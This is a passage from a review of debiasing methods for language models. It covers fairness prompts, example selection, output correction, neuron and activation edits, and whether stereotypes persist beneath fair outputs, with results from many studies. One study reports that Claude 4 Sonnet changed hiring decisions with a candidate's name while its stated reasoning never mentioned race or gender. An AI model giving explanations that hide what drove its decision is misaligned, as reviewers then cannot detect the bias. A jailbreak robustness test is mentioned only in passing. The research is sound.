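|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 83 / 0.36 | 62 / 0.82 | 67 / 0.49 | 76 / 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B, optimised instruction | 81 / 0.55 | 70 / 0.90 | 66 / 0.94 | 71 / 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, soft prompt | 75 / 0.90 | 65 / 0.97 | 56 / 0.92 | 75 / 0.85 |
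| Mistral 7B, chosen examples | 80 / 0.93 | 57 / 0.95 | 66 / 0.93 | 76 / 0.99 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, original | 79 / 0.51 | 47 / 0.72 | 65 / 0.83 | 71 / 0.85 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, optimised instruction | 78 / 0.95 | 58 / 0.94 | 64 / 0.99 | 72 / 0.92 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, chosen examples | 76 / 0.91 | 46 / 0.97 | 64 / 0.93 | 73 / 0.93 |
| Llama 3 70B, original | 78 / 0.53 | 58 / 0.85 | 61 / 0.81 | 75 / 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, self-refinement | 71 / 0.89 | 56 / 0.92 | 60 / 0.76 | 74 / 0.87 |
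| Claude Sonnet, original | 79 / 0.50 | 66 / 0.93 | 63 / 0.77 | 76 / 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet, self-refinement | 73 / 0.98 | 63 / 0.97 | 64 / 0.72 | 75 / 0.90 |

Chosen examples were the most dependable method, with a ratio above 0.9 in every case. Optimised instructions usually reduced accuracy only slightly and sometimes improved it, but no instruction raised Mistral's ratio above 0.55 on Adult. Soft prompts lowered Mistral's accuracy by 8 points on Adult and 11 on ACS Coverage. Self-refinement worked well on Adult, though it lowered accuracy by 6 or 7 points, but it made both models less balanced on ACS Coverage. For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional decision-tree model on 50 labelled records with a fairness constraint, and it had an accuracy of 76% and a ratio of 0.57 on Adult.

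The parity ratios are probably too optimistic, because the researchers measured parity on the test records and used the same measurements to pick the prompts. They had set aside 50 labelled records for comparing prompts, but used them only to measure accuracy. If an instruction led a model to select 30% of each sex in the long run, chance alone would typically put the rates about two percentage points apart in a sample of 500 women and 500 men, for a ratio of around 0.93. A ratio of 0.999, picked from 100 attempts, is therefore partly due to luck. The large improvements, such as Mistral's rise from 0.36 to 0.93 on Adult, are much too big for chance to explain.

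Improving parity can also make error rates less equal. Cherepanova and colleagues also report a ratio for equalised odds, which requires false positive and true positive rates to match across groups. When chosen examples raised Mistral's parity ratio on ACS Income from 0.86 to 0.99, its equalised odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59. A developer who wanted equal error rates would need labelled outcomes and a loop that measured those rates.

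### Choosing examples for balance

*Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (2024) found that favouring examples from under-represented groups in the prompt made predictions on tabular data considerably fairer. Its selection method clusters the training records, then runs a genetic search that scores sets of examples on fairness and accuracy and repeatedly modifies the best ones.

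Such a search can select an inaccurate model if it relies on a fairness score alone. *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) compared ways of choosing examples and found that the fairest models often performed worse than random guessing. A model that performs equally badly for every group has no gap between groups, so the researchers excluded these worse-than-random models from the fairness comparison. On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, the fairest remaining prompted model scored about 25 points below a fair BERT-based classifier on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100.

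The title of *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests a similar method, but the paper uses "fairness" to mean balance between answer labels. The researchers put a meaningless input such as "[N/A]" after a set of examples and measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible answers:

fair(prompt) = −Σ p(y | prompt, "[N/A]") log p(y | prompt, "[N/A]"), summed over the labels y.

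The score is the entropy of the distribution over the labels. With two labels, it is 0.69 if each has a probability of 0.5, and 0.33 if the split is 0.9 to 0.1. One of Ma and colleagues' search methods builds the prompt by repeatedly adding the example that raises the score the most. They report relative improvements of more than 10% on various tasks.

A prompt with a perfect score could still lead the model to reject more women than men, because the score is based on a meaningless input that mentions neither. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the bias they measure differs from social bias, and suggest that their approach could extend to social bias. Their results are evidence about accuracy, not about fairness between social groups.

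### Correcting a toxicity classifier

*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* compares fairness instructions with two methods from conventional machine learning. It tests them on toxicity classification, using Google's PaLM 2 S and 21,577 test comments. Comments are grouped by the identity they mention, regardless of who wrote them. The Muslim and Jewish groups fared worst, with false positive rates 1.89 and 1.48 times the Christian rate. For comments about bisexual people, the ratio was 0.72, so the errors did not disadvantage every minority group.

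The researchers added one of three instructions to the prompt. The first asked the model to "be as fair as possible when making a decision". The second asked for fairness in decisions about comments that mention religion, and the third in decisions about comments that mention a particular group, such as Jewish people. Each instruction either left a large gap between groups or narrowed it by making the classifier less accurate, and false positive rates for the Muslim and Jewish groups stayed about 40% above the Christian rate. Oddly, the two more general instructions slightly improved accuracy in some cases.

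None of the three sentences describes the kind of mistake the model makes. For example, a request to be fair about comments on Judaism doesn't mention that the model flags too many harmless ones. The researchers tried only these few hand-written prompts and did not search for better ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether a loop like fair prompt optimisation would have worked.

The first conventional method adds a penalty during training:

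L = L_CE(Ŷ, Y) + λ D(Ŷ; G | Y = 0).

L_CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for learning the correct labels. G is the group, and Y = 0 restricts the penalty to harmless comments, where every toxic label is a false positive. D measures how far the classifier's scores for one group differ from its scores for the other, and λ sets how much fairness counts. The researchers use the maximum mean discrepancy for D. In its squared form, for scores a from one group and b from the other,

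MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where k is a measure of similarity between two scores. If scores from different groups are on average as similar as scores from the same group, the terms cancel and the penalty is zero.

The researchers could not train the prompted classifier with a penalty because prompting involves no training. They instead applied the penalty to a small classifier that takes PaLM 2's final internal vectors as input. This classifier was more accurate than the prompted one but started out less fair, with ratios of 2.24 for Muslims and 1.71 for Jews. The penalty gave it the best balance between fairness and accuracy, ahead of both the fairness prompts and the correction described next.

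The second conventional method corrects the decisions afterwards. A small separate model produces its own probabilities for "toxic" and "harmless", and the program multiplies them by the language model's probabilities and rescales:

p_corrected(y | x) ∝ p_original(y | x) × p_correction(y | x).

If PaLM 2 gives "toxic" a probability of 0.6 and the correction gives it 0.3, the products are 0.18 for "toxic" and 0.28 for "harmless", so the corrected probability of "toxic" is 0.18 / 0.46, or 0.39. The researchers train the correction with the loss

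L = KL(p_corrected ‖ p_original) + λ D(Ŷ; G | Y = 0).

The KL term keeps the corrected predictions close to PaLM 2's own, and the penalty is the same as before. Unlike any of the instructions, this method improved the prompted classifier's fairness without a severe loss of accuracy.

The correction leaves PaLM 2's weights and prompt unchanged, so it is neither weight-based nor prompt-based debiasing. It needs the language model's probabilities for the two answers. It also needs group labels, but only for training. A correction trained on PaLM 2 S also made the larger PaLM 2 L fairer, though accuracy fell more. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) takes a related approach to closed models. It prompts the model to predict both the answer and the person's group, then uses the predicted probabilities to correct the decisions outside the model.

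### Instructions against discrimination in hiring and admissions

The studies so far compare groups of real people or comments that differ in many ways. Four studies of written instructions instead give the model the same applicant several times, changing only the name, pronoun or stated group, so any difference in approval rates must come from that change. An instruction to ignore race or sex is therefore much more likely to work in these tests, because a model that obeyed it would approve all groups at the same rate.

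Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) obtained the most encouraging result, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They had a language model write short scenarios for 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve housing or finance, and gave the scenarios to Claude 2.0. Their discrimination score measures how far the log-odds of a favourable answer shift with the person's group. Instructions stating that discrimination is illegal, or that the decision must ignore demographic characteristics, lowered the score to about 0.15. At that score, if one group had a 50% chance of approval, another would have about a 54% chance. The decisions remained about 92% correlated with the originals, so the model had not begun to approve or reject everyone.

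Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tried similar instructions on two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models decided whether a university should admit an applicant or a company should hire one, based on a few facts such as grades and recommendation letters. Each applicant's name suggested that they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. Gemma admitted 62% of the white applicants and 50% of the Black ones.

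Their bias score is the standard deviation of the four decisions on each set of qualifications, averaged over all sets and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if race never changes the decision and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. Gemma's original score of 13.5 means the decision depended on the name for roughly 30% of the profiles. The table gives results for admissions, with changes in the overall acceptance rate in percentage points.

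| Added instruction | Gemma, bias score | Gemma, change in acceptance | Llama, bias score | Llama, change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 0 | 14.2 | 0 |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | −25 | 0.9 | +47 |
| The same, adding that it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | −13 | 0.1 | +48 |
| No support for affirmative action | 0.0 | −55 | 16.5 | +28 |
| It is "very important" that demographics have no influence | 5.5 | −52 | 0.0 | +48 |

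Every low score in the table comes from a model that gave nearly everyone the same answer. Gemma rejected all applicants when the prompt disavowed affirmative action, and Llama accepted almost all of them when told not to discriminate. Both results count as perfectly fair by this measure but are useless for choosing between applicants. Repeating the word "very" four times pushed Gemma even closer to rejecting everyone.

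These models also followed the rest of the prompt poorly. The prompt described a university that admits 1% of applicants, but Gemma admitted 55%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that follow instructions reliably.

### Realistic job descriptions

Larger models can fail too. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters screen real résumés from IT workers. Each prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, including one from Tamkin and colleagues that forbids discrimination for or against historically disadvantaged groups.

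With little other context, the gaps in interview rates between Black and white candidates were close to zero. The researchers then added ordinary details such as the employer's name, the job's location and text from the employer's careers page. With the description of Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model grew from 2 points to 11. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and gaps for single instructions reached 15 points. Where a gap appeared, it always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

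The preference stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted passages from Meta's page about the value of different voices and backgrounds, which might have encouraged it. It also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

When the prompt included Meta's description, asking the commercial models for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the candidate's name and pronoun. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a reviewer who read only the explanations would have no reason to suspect bias. In one pair, the model treated a long military career as grounds for an interview under one name and as a weakness under the other.

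The success in the simple tests may be partly due to high acceptance rates. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in those tests, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. With the realistic context they accepted 40% to 83%, so more candidates were borderline, and a small preference can change the decision in those cases. The 2023 and 2025 results may conflict less than they seem to if instructions remove a strong preference but leave a weak one that matters only in close cases.

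### Editing the model's representation of race

Both of the 2025 studies also tried changing the model's internal vectors at run time, with the weights and the prompt left alone. Nguyen and Tan looked for a "race subspace", a part of the hidden state that carries the race suggested by the name. For a projection P onto this subspace, they replaced the hidden state h(t) of one applicant with

h′(t) = (I − P) h(t) + P h(s),

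which keeps everything about applicant t except the part in the subspace and takes that part from applicant s. They trained P so that this swap would affect the decision in the same way as swapping the names. On new cases, it did so up to 85% of the time for Gemma.

To debias the models, Nguyen and Tan gave every applicant the average value in the subspace. Gemma's bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring, while acceptance rates rose by only 5 and 2 points. For Llama, the method worked in admissions but not in hiring. The method was also sensitive to format. A subspace found with applications written as prose failed when the same information was in a bulleted list, where averaging lowered Gemma's acceptance rate by 37 points.

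Karvonen and Marks used a single direction for race and another for gender. Each direction u comes from the difference between the model's average vectors for two groups, and b is the midpoint between the groups' positions along it. The edit is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u.

If the average position is 3 for white-sounding names and 7 for Black-sounding names, b is 5, and the edit moves every candidate to 5. The researchers apply the edit at every layer and every word, whereas Nguyen and Tan changed one layer at the last word of the prompt, which may be why the researchers' edit transferred better. Although the directions came from short synthetic scenarios, the edit reduced the gaps on real résumés to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network.

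The edit had side effects on some models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by at most half a point for two of the four models and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. That model's overall acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But raising one group to the other's level increases the average by only half the gap, or about 6 points for the largest gap they report. The edit must therefore have made this model more lenient in general. The edit also requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could not apply it to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

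### A prompt that asks for diversity and fairness

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to act as hiring managers. For each of 120 real résumés, with gender indicated by names or pronouns, the models rated the candidate's qualifications, decided whether to hire and proposed a salary. The study grew out of a 2024 thesis, and the models tested, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, date from early 2024 or before.

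Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet most of them offered women less money. The average pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. An instruction to favour women would therefore have narrowed the pay gap but widened the hiring gap.

The researchers tried two prompt changes, asking the model for a reason with each answer and telling it to uphold "company values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating candidates in a fair and unbiased way. Neither change consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

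Adding the sentence about diversity strengthened the evidence of a gender difference in hiring decisions for six of the seven models, all except GPT-4. For GPT-3.5, the difference between candidates with different pronouns went from not significant (p = 0.26) to highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻⁸⁷). A model could take the sentence as a request to hire more women. The instruction from Tamkin and colleagues rules out that reading by explicitly forbidding positive discrimination.

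Gerszberg and colleagues compute their bias measure from p-values, which makes it a poor indicator of a gap's size. They subtract each p-value from 1 and average the results, so a tiny but consistent difference across thousands of queries scores nearly 1, as does a huge one. A prompt could halve the gap in hiring rates without noticeably changing the score. The finding that neither prompt worked consistently is therefore less precise than the acceptance gaps that Karvonen and Marks report.

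### What accounts for the different results

| Study | Models | Information about each person | Effect of written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | A short scenario | Much less discrimination, with similar decisions otherwise |
| Nguyen and Tan | Gemma 2B, Llama 3.2 3B | A name and a few qualifications | More bias, or nearly the same answer for everyone |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models | A real résumé, with or without details about the employer | Gaps near zero without the details, up to 12 points on average with them |
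| Gerszberg and colleagues | Seven models from early 2024 or before | A real résumé | No consistent improvement |

Model size explains part of the pattern. Given fairness instructions, models with two or three billion weights changed their answers for everyone, while Claude 2.0 mainly changed the part that depended on the group. But GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet are more capable than Claude 2.0 and still showed gaps, so the task must matter too. The simplest tests leave out a careers page and a limit on the number of interviews, which are both normal parts of hiring.

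Wording matters, but no study isolates its effect across all these settings. Karvonen and Marks come closest, since they used an instruction from the successful 2023 study and three others on the same résumés. Good wording did not prevent gaps once they added details about the employer.

The direction of the bias also differs between models. Gemma 2B favoured white applicants over Black ones, while the models that Karvonen and Marks tested did the opposite. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, with 24,024 pairs of applications each, and found that the direction reversed across model generations. Only one of the 14 favoured white-sounding names. For gender, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a preference for women as widespread in current models, but cites a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the male-oriented language of job advertisements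 when it assessed candidates. An instruction that leans towards women, like some that fair prompt optimisation produced, could therefore close the gap in one model but widen it in another. A developer would have to repeat the measuring loop for each new model, using prompts that include the employer's real job description and selection limits.

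## Whether stereotypes remain when the outputs change

A model can meet a fairness constraint on one set of prompts and break it on others. Suppose an added instruction makes a model treat "the Muslim" and "the Christian" alike, but the difference returns when the text says that one man prays five times a day. The instruction then hides the stereotype in some outputs but does not remove it from the model.

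Researchers test whether a stereotype remains in a model's behaviour by rewording the prompt and checking whether the stereotype reappears. They also look for it in the model's internal vectors. These vectors may contain information that the model never uses, so researchers have to check whether changing them changes the output.

A useful standard for removal is that the stereotype stays out of the model's outputs when the wording changes, when the text refers to the group indirectly, and after further training. Requiring that removal leave no trace would be too strict, because a model needs to encode the fact that most nurses are women to answer questions about employment, and a researcher could find that information in its vectors.

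### Word embeddings

The argument about concealment predates prompting. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, studied word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector. Researchers had defined the gender bias of a word w as its projection on a gender direction:

bias(w) = w · (he − she).

One debiasing method set this projection to zero for every word that should be neutral. Another trained new vectors with most of the gender information in a single coordinate, which users could drop. Both methods did well by the definition above.

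Gonen and Goldberg object that debiasing leaves the distances between neutral words nearly unchanged. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". They tested whether they could still tell, from the debiased vectors of the words with the strongest original bias, which gender each word had been closer to.

| Test | Projection set to zero | Gender coordinate dropped |
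|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters, agreement with original gender (%) | 99.9 → 92.5 | 100 → 85.6 |
| Classifier trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000, accuracy (%) | 98.3 → 88.9 | 98.7 → 96.5 |
| Correlation between a word's original bias and its share of male-leaning neighbours | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.74 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows, so most of the gender information remained. But some of that information is part of the words' ordinary meaning. The most male-leaning words include "rookie" and "training camp", and the most female-leaning include "bra" and "breastfeeding". No method could bring these figures down to 50% without breaking up groups of related words, such as sporting terms, which would make the embedding useless.

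In a more telling test, they replaced words like "he" and "girl" with first names such as Paul and Lisa, and the names were still significantly associated with career or family words, and with science or the arts. The debiasing had worked for the words its designers used to define gender, but the association remained for other words for the same groups.

### Models that pass direct tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar pattern in chat models. GPT-4 correctly declined to name anyone in 98% of the ambiguous BBQ questions they gave it. They then used a word association test, which asks a model to write one of two group words, such as "girl" or "boy", after each word in a shuffled list. For science and the humanities, the score is

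bias = (share of "girl" words from the humanities) + (share of "boy" words from science) − 1.

In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven subjects, five of them in the humanities, and "boy" after seven others, five of them sciences. This gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1. When choosing between "black" and "white", GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

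Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, and larger models tended to show more of it. However, the test required the models to write one of two words each time, with only their associations to base the choice on, and they never refused.

A second test measures bias in decisions. The model writes profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggests who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Most models assigned the management workshop to Ben more often. The bias was weaker than in the word lists but again appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 showed less bias when the researchers described only one person and asked a yes-or-no question. Marcuzzi and colleagues later found a similar difference between isolated and comparative questions.

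Bai and colleagues also report that the word associations predict the decisions. A one-point increase in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its decisions may simply have stayed consistent with what it had just written, such as "Ben" after "management". The researchers acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word lists, which limits what the decisions reveal about real use.

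Newer models still show the associations, and having the models reason before answering reduces the associations in only some of them. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on 15 of the stereotypes.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
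| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first row compares two different models, so the Claude result is cleaner. Apsel and Jones also tested words with no social content. "Cause" is neutral in itself but usually precedes something bad, while "restore" usually precedes something good, and the models link "cause" with unpleasant words and "restore" with pleasant ones. Reasoning did not weaken these links in any model, so it doesn't loosen associations in general. Apsel and Jones favour a plausible explanation, that reasoning brings in values the models learned in training. They warn that the lower scores may reflect better answers on this one task, and that the bias may still appear elsewhere.

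### Cues in place of group names

For *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) rewrote BBQ questions so that they never name a group. For example, "the old man" becomes "Person A", and the text adds that Person A has wrinkles. To find such cues, they took 140 candidates from a database of everyday associations and asked 110 people which group, if any, each one suggested. They kept the 60 on which people substantially agreed.

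On ambiguous questions, the average accuracy of eight models with downloadable weights fell from 87% with group names to 27% with cues. Their average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the added sentence was irrelevant, such as "Person A has a blue pen", accuracy was at least 93%, so the format of the questions doesn't explain the drop.

A cue might still look like a hint. If a short text mentions one person's wrinkles and is followed by a question about who has trouble remembering things, the wrinkles seem to be there for a reason, while mentioning a blue pen suggests no answer. Vedula and colleagues removed questions that a cue would answer directly, such as who walks faster when the cue is about walking, but the cues would still seem relevant to the remaining questions.

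Three commercial models also answered "unknown" less often with cues, but their errors were less one-sided. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 89% to 42%, while its bias score fell from 0.12 to 0.09. Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 98% to 68%, and its bias score rose from 0.02 to 0.10. A model can therefore answer "unknown" less often without giving mostly stereotyped answers.

Questions about region whose text contains the answer give the clearest sign that the models' corrections depend on wording. When the questions named regions, Mistral-7B had a bias score of −0.64 and Llama-3.3-70B had one of −0.50, so both often contradicted the text to avoid a stereotype. When the questions used cues instead, the models' scores were between 0.01 and 0.07, so the overcorrection evidently depended on seeing the name of a group.

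Vedula and colleagues then tested three kinds of debiasing prompt on the ambiguous questions with cues:

- An instruction to be fair and avoid stereotypes lowered the average bias score of the eight models from 0.31 to 0.13.
- A request to reason step by step also lowered it to 0.13, but accuracy reached only 56%, and the bias of one small model, Phi-4-mini, rose slightly.
- The fairness instruction with five solved examples lowered it to 0.06 and raised accuracy to 89%.

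They conclude that instructions and reasoning fail to close the gap substantially, which understates a reduction of more than half. Prompts written for explicit bias also partly reduce bias in response to cues. Caste bias was the most persistent, averaging 0.60 without a debiasing prompt and 0.23 with the examples, though it was still 0.56 for Llama-3.3-70B.

The examples may also have taught the models to answer "unknown" too readily, as other debiasing prompts have done. Vedula and colleagues leave "unknown" replies out when they calculate accuracy on questions with a known answer, so the published accuracy cannot rule this out.

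### The way a user writes

A prompt can also carry information about its writer. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style added features that linguists have found more often in women's English, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and the other removed them. Three people compared 60 of the rewritten requests with the originals. For 57 of them, a majority judged that the request was still for the same thing.

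GPT-4 and three open models tended to answer prompts in the first style with shorter words and more readable text, especially in emails and job applications. GPT-4's replies were also less formal. According to Van Koevering and Field, the models were not simply copying the prompt's style, since a prompt's complexity explained at most 34% of the variation in the reply's complexity. Some of the difference may also lie in the conversational text around the document. In one of their examples, the user writes "Let's compose an email together", and the reply opens with a friendly sentence about being happy to help before giving the draft.

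The researchers also added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. The name had virtually no effect on the replies. An audit that swapped names would have missed that users who write in the two styles were getting different documents.

This is stronger evidence of unequal service than of a hidden stereotype. If hedges changed the output because the model associates them with women, a woman's name should have some effect too. The model may instead associate a tentative, friendly request with a user who wants a friendly email. Van Koevering and Field suggest that style and names share a mechanism, since both are easiest to detect in the same layer of a small Llama model. But they also describe the two signals as largely independent within that layer.

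Mitigation is hard in either case. Users could have their requests rephrased, but that uses extra tokens and puts the burden on people who write in a certain way. A company could standardise prompts automatically, but this would sometimes override a style the user wanted. The researchers also tried shifting the internal vectors of the small Llama model along the direction that separates the styles. This changed the style of the output, but the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of strengths. They would prefer to train models to write for the reader of the document, whatever the style of the request.

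### What internal measurements can show

To find a stereotype in a model's vectors, researchers usually train a small classifier, called a probe, on those vectors. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) used probes on vectors from the model's written reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or "unknown". Most of the probes predicted the answer well even when a prompt had asked for step-by-step reasoning, though less well in two of the models. This is little evidence of a concealed stereotype, because a model's vectors produce its answer and should therefore predict that answer whether or not a stereotype influenced it.

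Altering the vectors is a better test. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined credit decisions by Gemma-3-12B-IT, which approved applicants with Black- and white-sounding names at equal rates. The model's internal vectors for the two groups still differed. Shifting the vectors of approved white-named applicants towards those of Black-named applicants flipped many more decisions than shifting the vectors of rejected Black-named applicants the other way. In normal use, the difference shrank to almost nothing in the model's last layer. The information could therefore still change a decision, although the outputs met the constraint.

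Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN DEBIAS*, looked for the parts of a model that do the correcting. They worked with Mistral-7B and two Llama models of eight billion weights, and defined a neuron as one column of the matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different words. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Collect ten ambiguous BBQ questions that the model answers with a stereotype and ten that it answers correctly.
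2. Switch off one neuron at a time and measure how far the model's hidden state moves on each question.
3. Select neurons whose effect is similar within each set of questions but different between the two sets.

The selected neurons made up less than 2% of the model's parameters and lay mostly in later layers. Switching them all off cut accuracy on ambiguous questions from 71% to 5% for Mistral, from 67% to 2% for Llama 3 and from 76% to 3% for Llama 3.1. Switching off random neurons instead lowered accuracy by only about a tenth.

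Zhang and colleagues describe this as a biased-response rate above 95%, which would mean that a small set of neurons had been suppressing stereotypes already in the model. The measurement doesn't establish that, because answers that go against the stereotype also count as errors. Random choice among the three options would score 33%, so a model that scores 3% is avoiding the "can't answer" option. The neurons may control whether the model declines to answer, and the split between stereotyped and opposite answers would show whether they also suppress stereotypes. They are not specific to fairness, since performance on other tasks fell by a third on average.

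### Editing neurons without changing the prompt

Lin and colleagues, whose tests of Auto-Debias on Llama appeared above, intervene at the last step before the model chooses a word. They first have the model reveal which words push it hardest towards one group, such as "nurturing" for gender. They then give it sentences that differ only in the group and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its predictions for those words. Each neuron feeding the final layer gets a score:

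score = h × ∫₀¹ (∂JSD/∂h, with the neuron set to αh) dα.

Here h is the neuron's normal activation, and α scales the activation gradually from zero to h. For a single neuron, the integral equals the divergence with the neuron on minus the divergence with it off. If those are 0.10 and 0.02, the score is 0.08. The method holds the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value for every input. A second version scores neurons by how confidently the model predicts a group from a word like "nurturing".

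The table compares the first version with two prompting methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The ideal StereoSet score is 50, and the ideal WinoBias gap is zero.

| Test | Original | Prefix prompt | Two-call prompt of Gallegos and colleagues | Neurons held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender | 77.3 | 81.9 | 78.0 | 69.8 |
| BBQ accuracy, ambiguous (%) | 54.5 | 75.1 | 87.7 | 74.5 |
| BBQ accuracy, disambiguated (%) | 91.2 | 86.1 | 73.0 | 89.0 |
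| WinoBias gap | 25.3 | 16.2 | 71.2 | 1.0 |

The two-call prompt gave the best accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions but nearly tripled the gap on WinoBias, where the model has to choose a pronoun and cannot answer "unknown". Holding neurons constant improved all the bias measures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the disambiguated questions, though the resulting gender score of 69.8 is still far from balanced.

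Even so, this method leaves the association in the model. Everything before the final layer works as it did, and releasing the neurons would restore the original behaviour. The method hides the stereotype more consistently than the prompts do, which may be all a user needs.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the neurons they had found on a mixture of ambiguous and disambiguated BBQ questions. They compared the result with a written fairness instruction and with LoRA training on the same questions. One test measures how often a model avoids agreeing with a bias that is expressed indirectly. Another adds a jailbreak, which is text designed to make the model ignore its safeguards, to BBQ questions. Higher scores are better on both.

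| Model and test | Original | Instruction | LoRA | Selected neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, indirect bias | 91.2 | 90.3 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3, indirect bias | 86.4 | 92.9 | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1, indirect bias | 73.8 | 82.2 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| Mistral, jailbreak | 46.9 | 39.5 | 91.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3, jailbreak | 34.5 | 76.0 | 89.5 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3.1, jailbreak | 49.1 | 77.2 | 90.7 | 88.5 |

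The instruction did about as well as training on indirect bias for both Llama models. The trained models did much better against jailbreaks, where hostile text can contradict an instruction in the same prompt. But they had also been trained on BBQ, which gives them an advantage on the jailbreak test. LoRA made all three models slightly worse on open-ended questions about fairness.

### When controlling the outputs is enough

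The main reply to the charge of concealment is that a model harms people through its outputs. If a bank uses one model with one prompt to assess one kind of application, it can measure the decisions on its own cases. An applicant is not harmed by a difference in Gemma's middle layers that does not affect the decision. Bai and colleagues add that a model with no stereotyped associations may not be desirable, since it might be unable to recognise a stereotype when asked.

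Methods other than prompting can also hide stereotypes without removing them. Both methods that Gonen and Goldberg criticised changed the embeddings. The chat models in Bai and colleagues' study had no debiasing prompt and had learned in training to pass the direct tests. The gap between group names and cues in *ImplicitBBQ* and Gemma's equal approval rates also came from training, without a debiasing prompt. These results count against the claim that changing the weights removes a stereotype. The evidence about prompts is narrower and consists mainly of the partial success of the three prompts on *ImplicitBBQ* and the failure of the two-call prompt on WinoBias.

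The reply depends on the use being fixed. A form with ten numerical entries may be fixed enough, but a covering letter brings in religion, age and class through the applicant's writing style and through details that no one listed in advance. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, a description of the employer was enough to bring back a gap. A developer who relies on a prompt therefore has to test it on text with the cues that real users supply.

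## Prompt-based and weight-based debiasing compared on the same tests

A developer with access to a model's weights can try to reduce its bias by writing a prompt or by retraining it. Most results so far don't show which works better, because each team tested its own method on its own choice of models. A fair comparison would run both kinds of method on the same models and questions, and would put as much effort into finding a good prompt as into finding good training data. It would measure general ability under every method, including prompting. It would also cover kinds of bias that the training data leave out, and include questions whose right answer names a person, because otherwise a model can get a perfect score by always declining to answer. Every comparison below falls short in some respect.

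### Five methods on BERT and GPT-2

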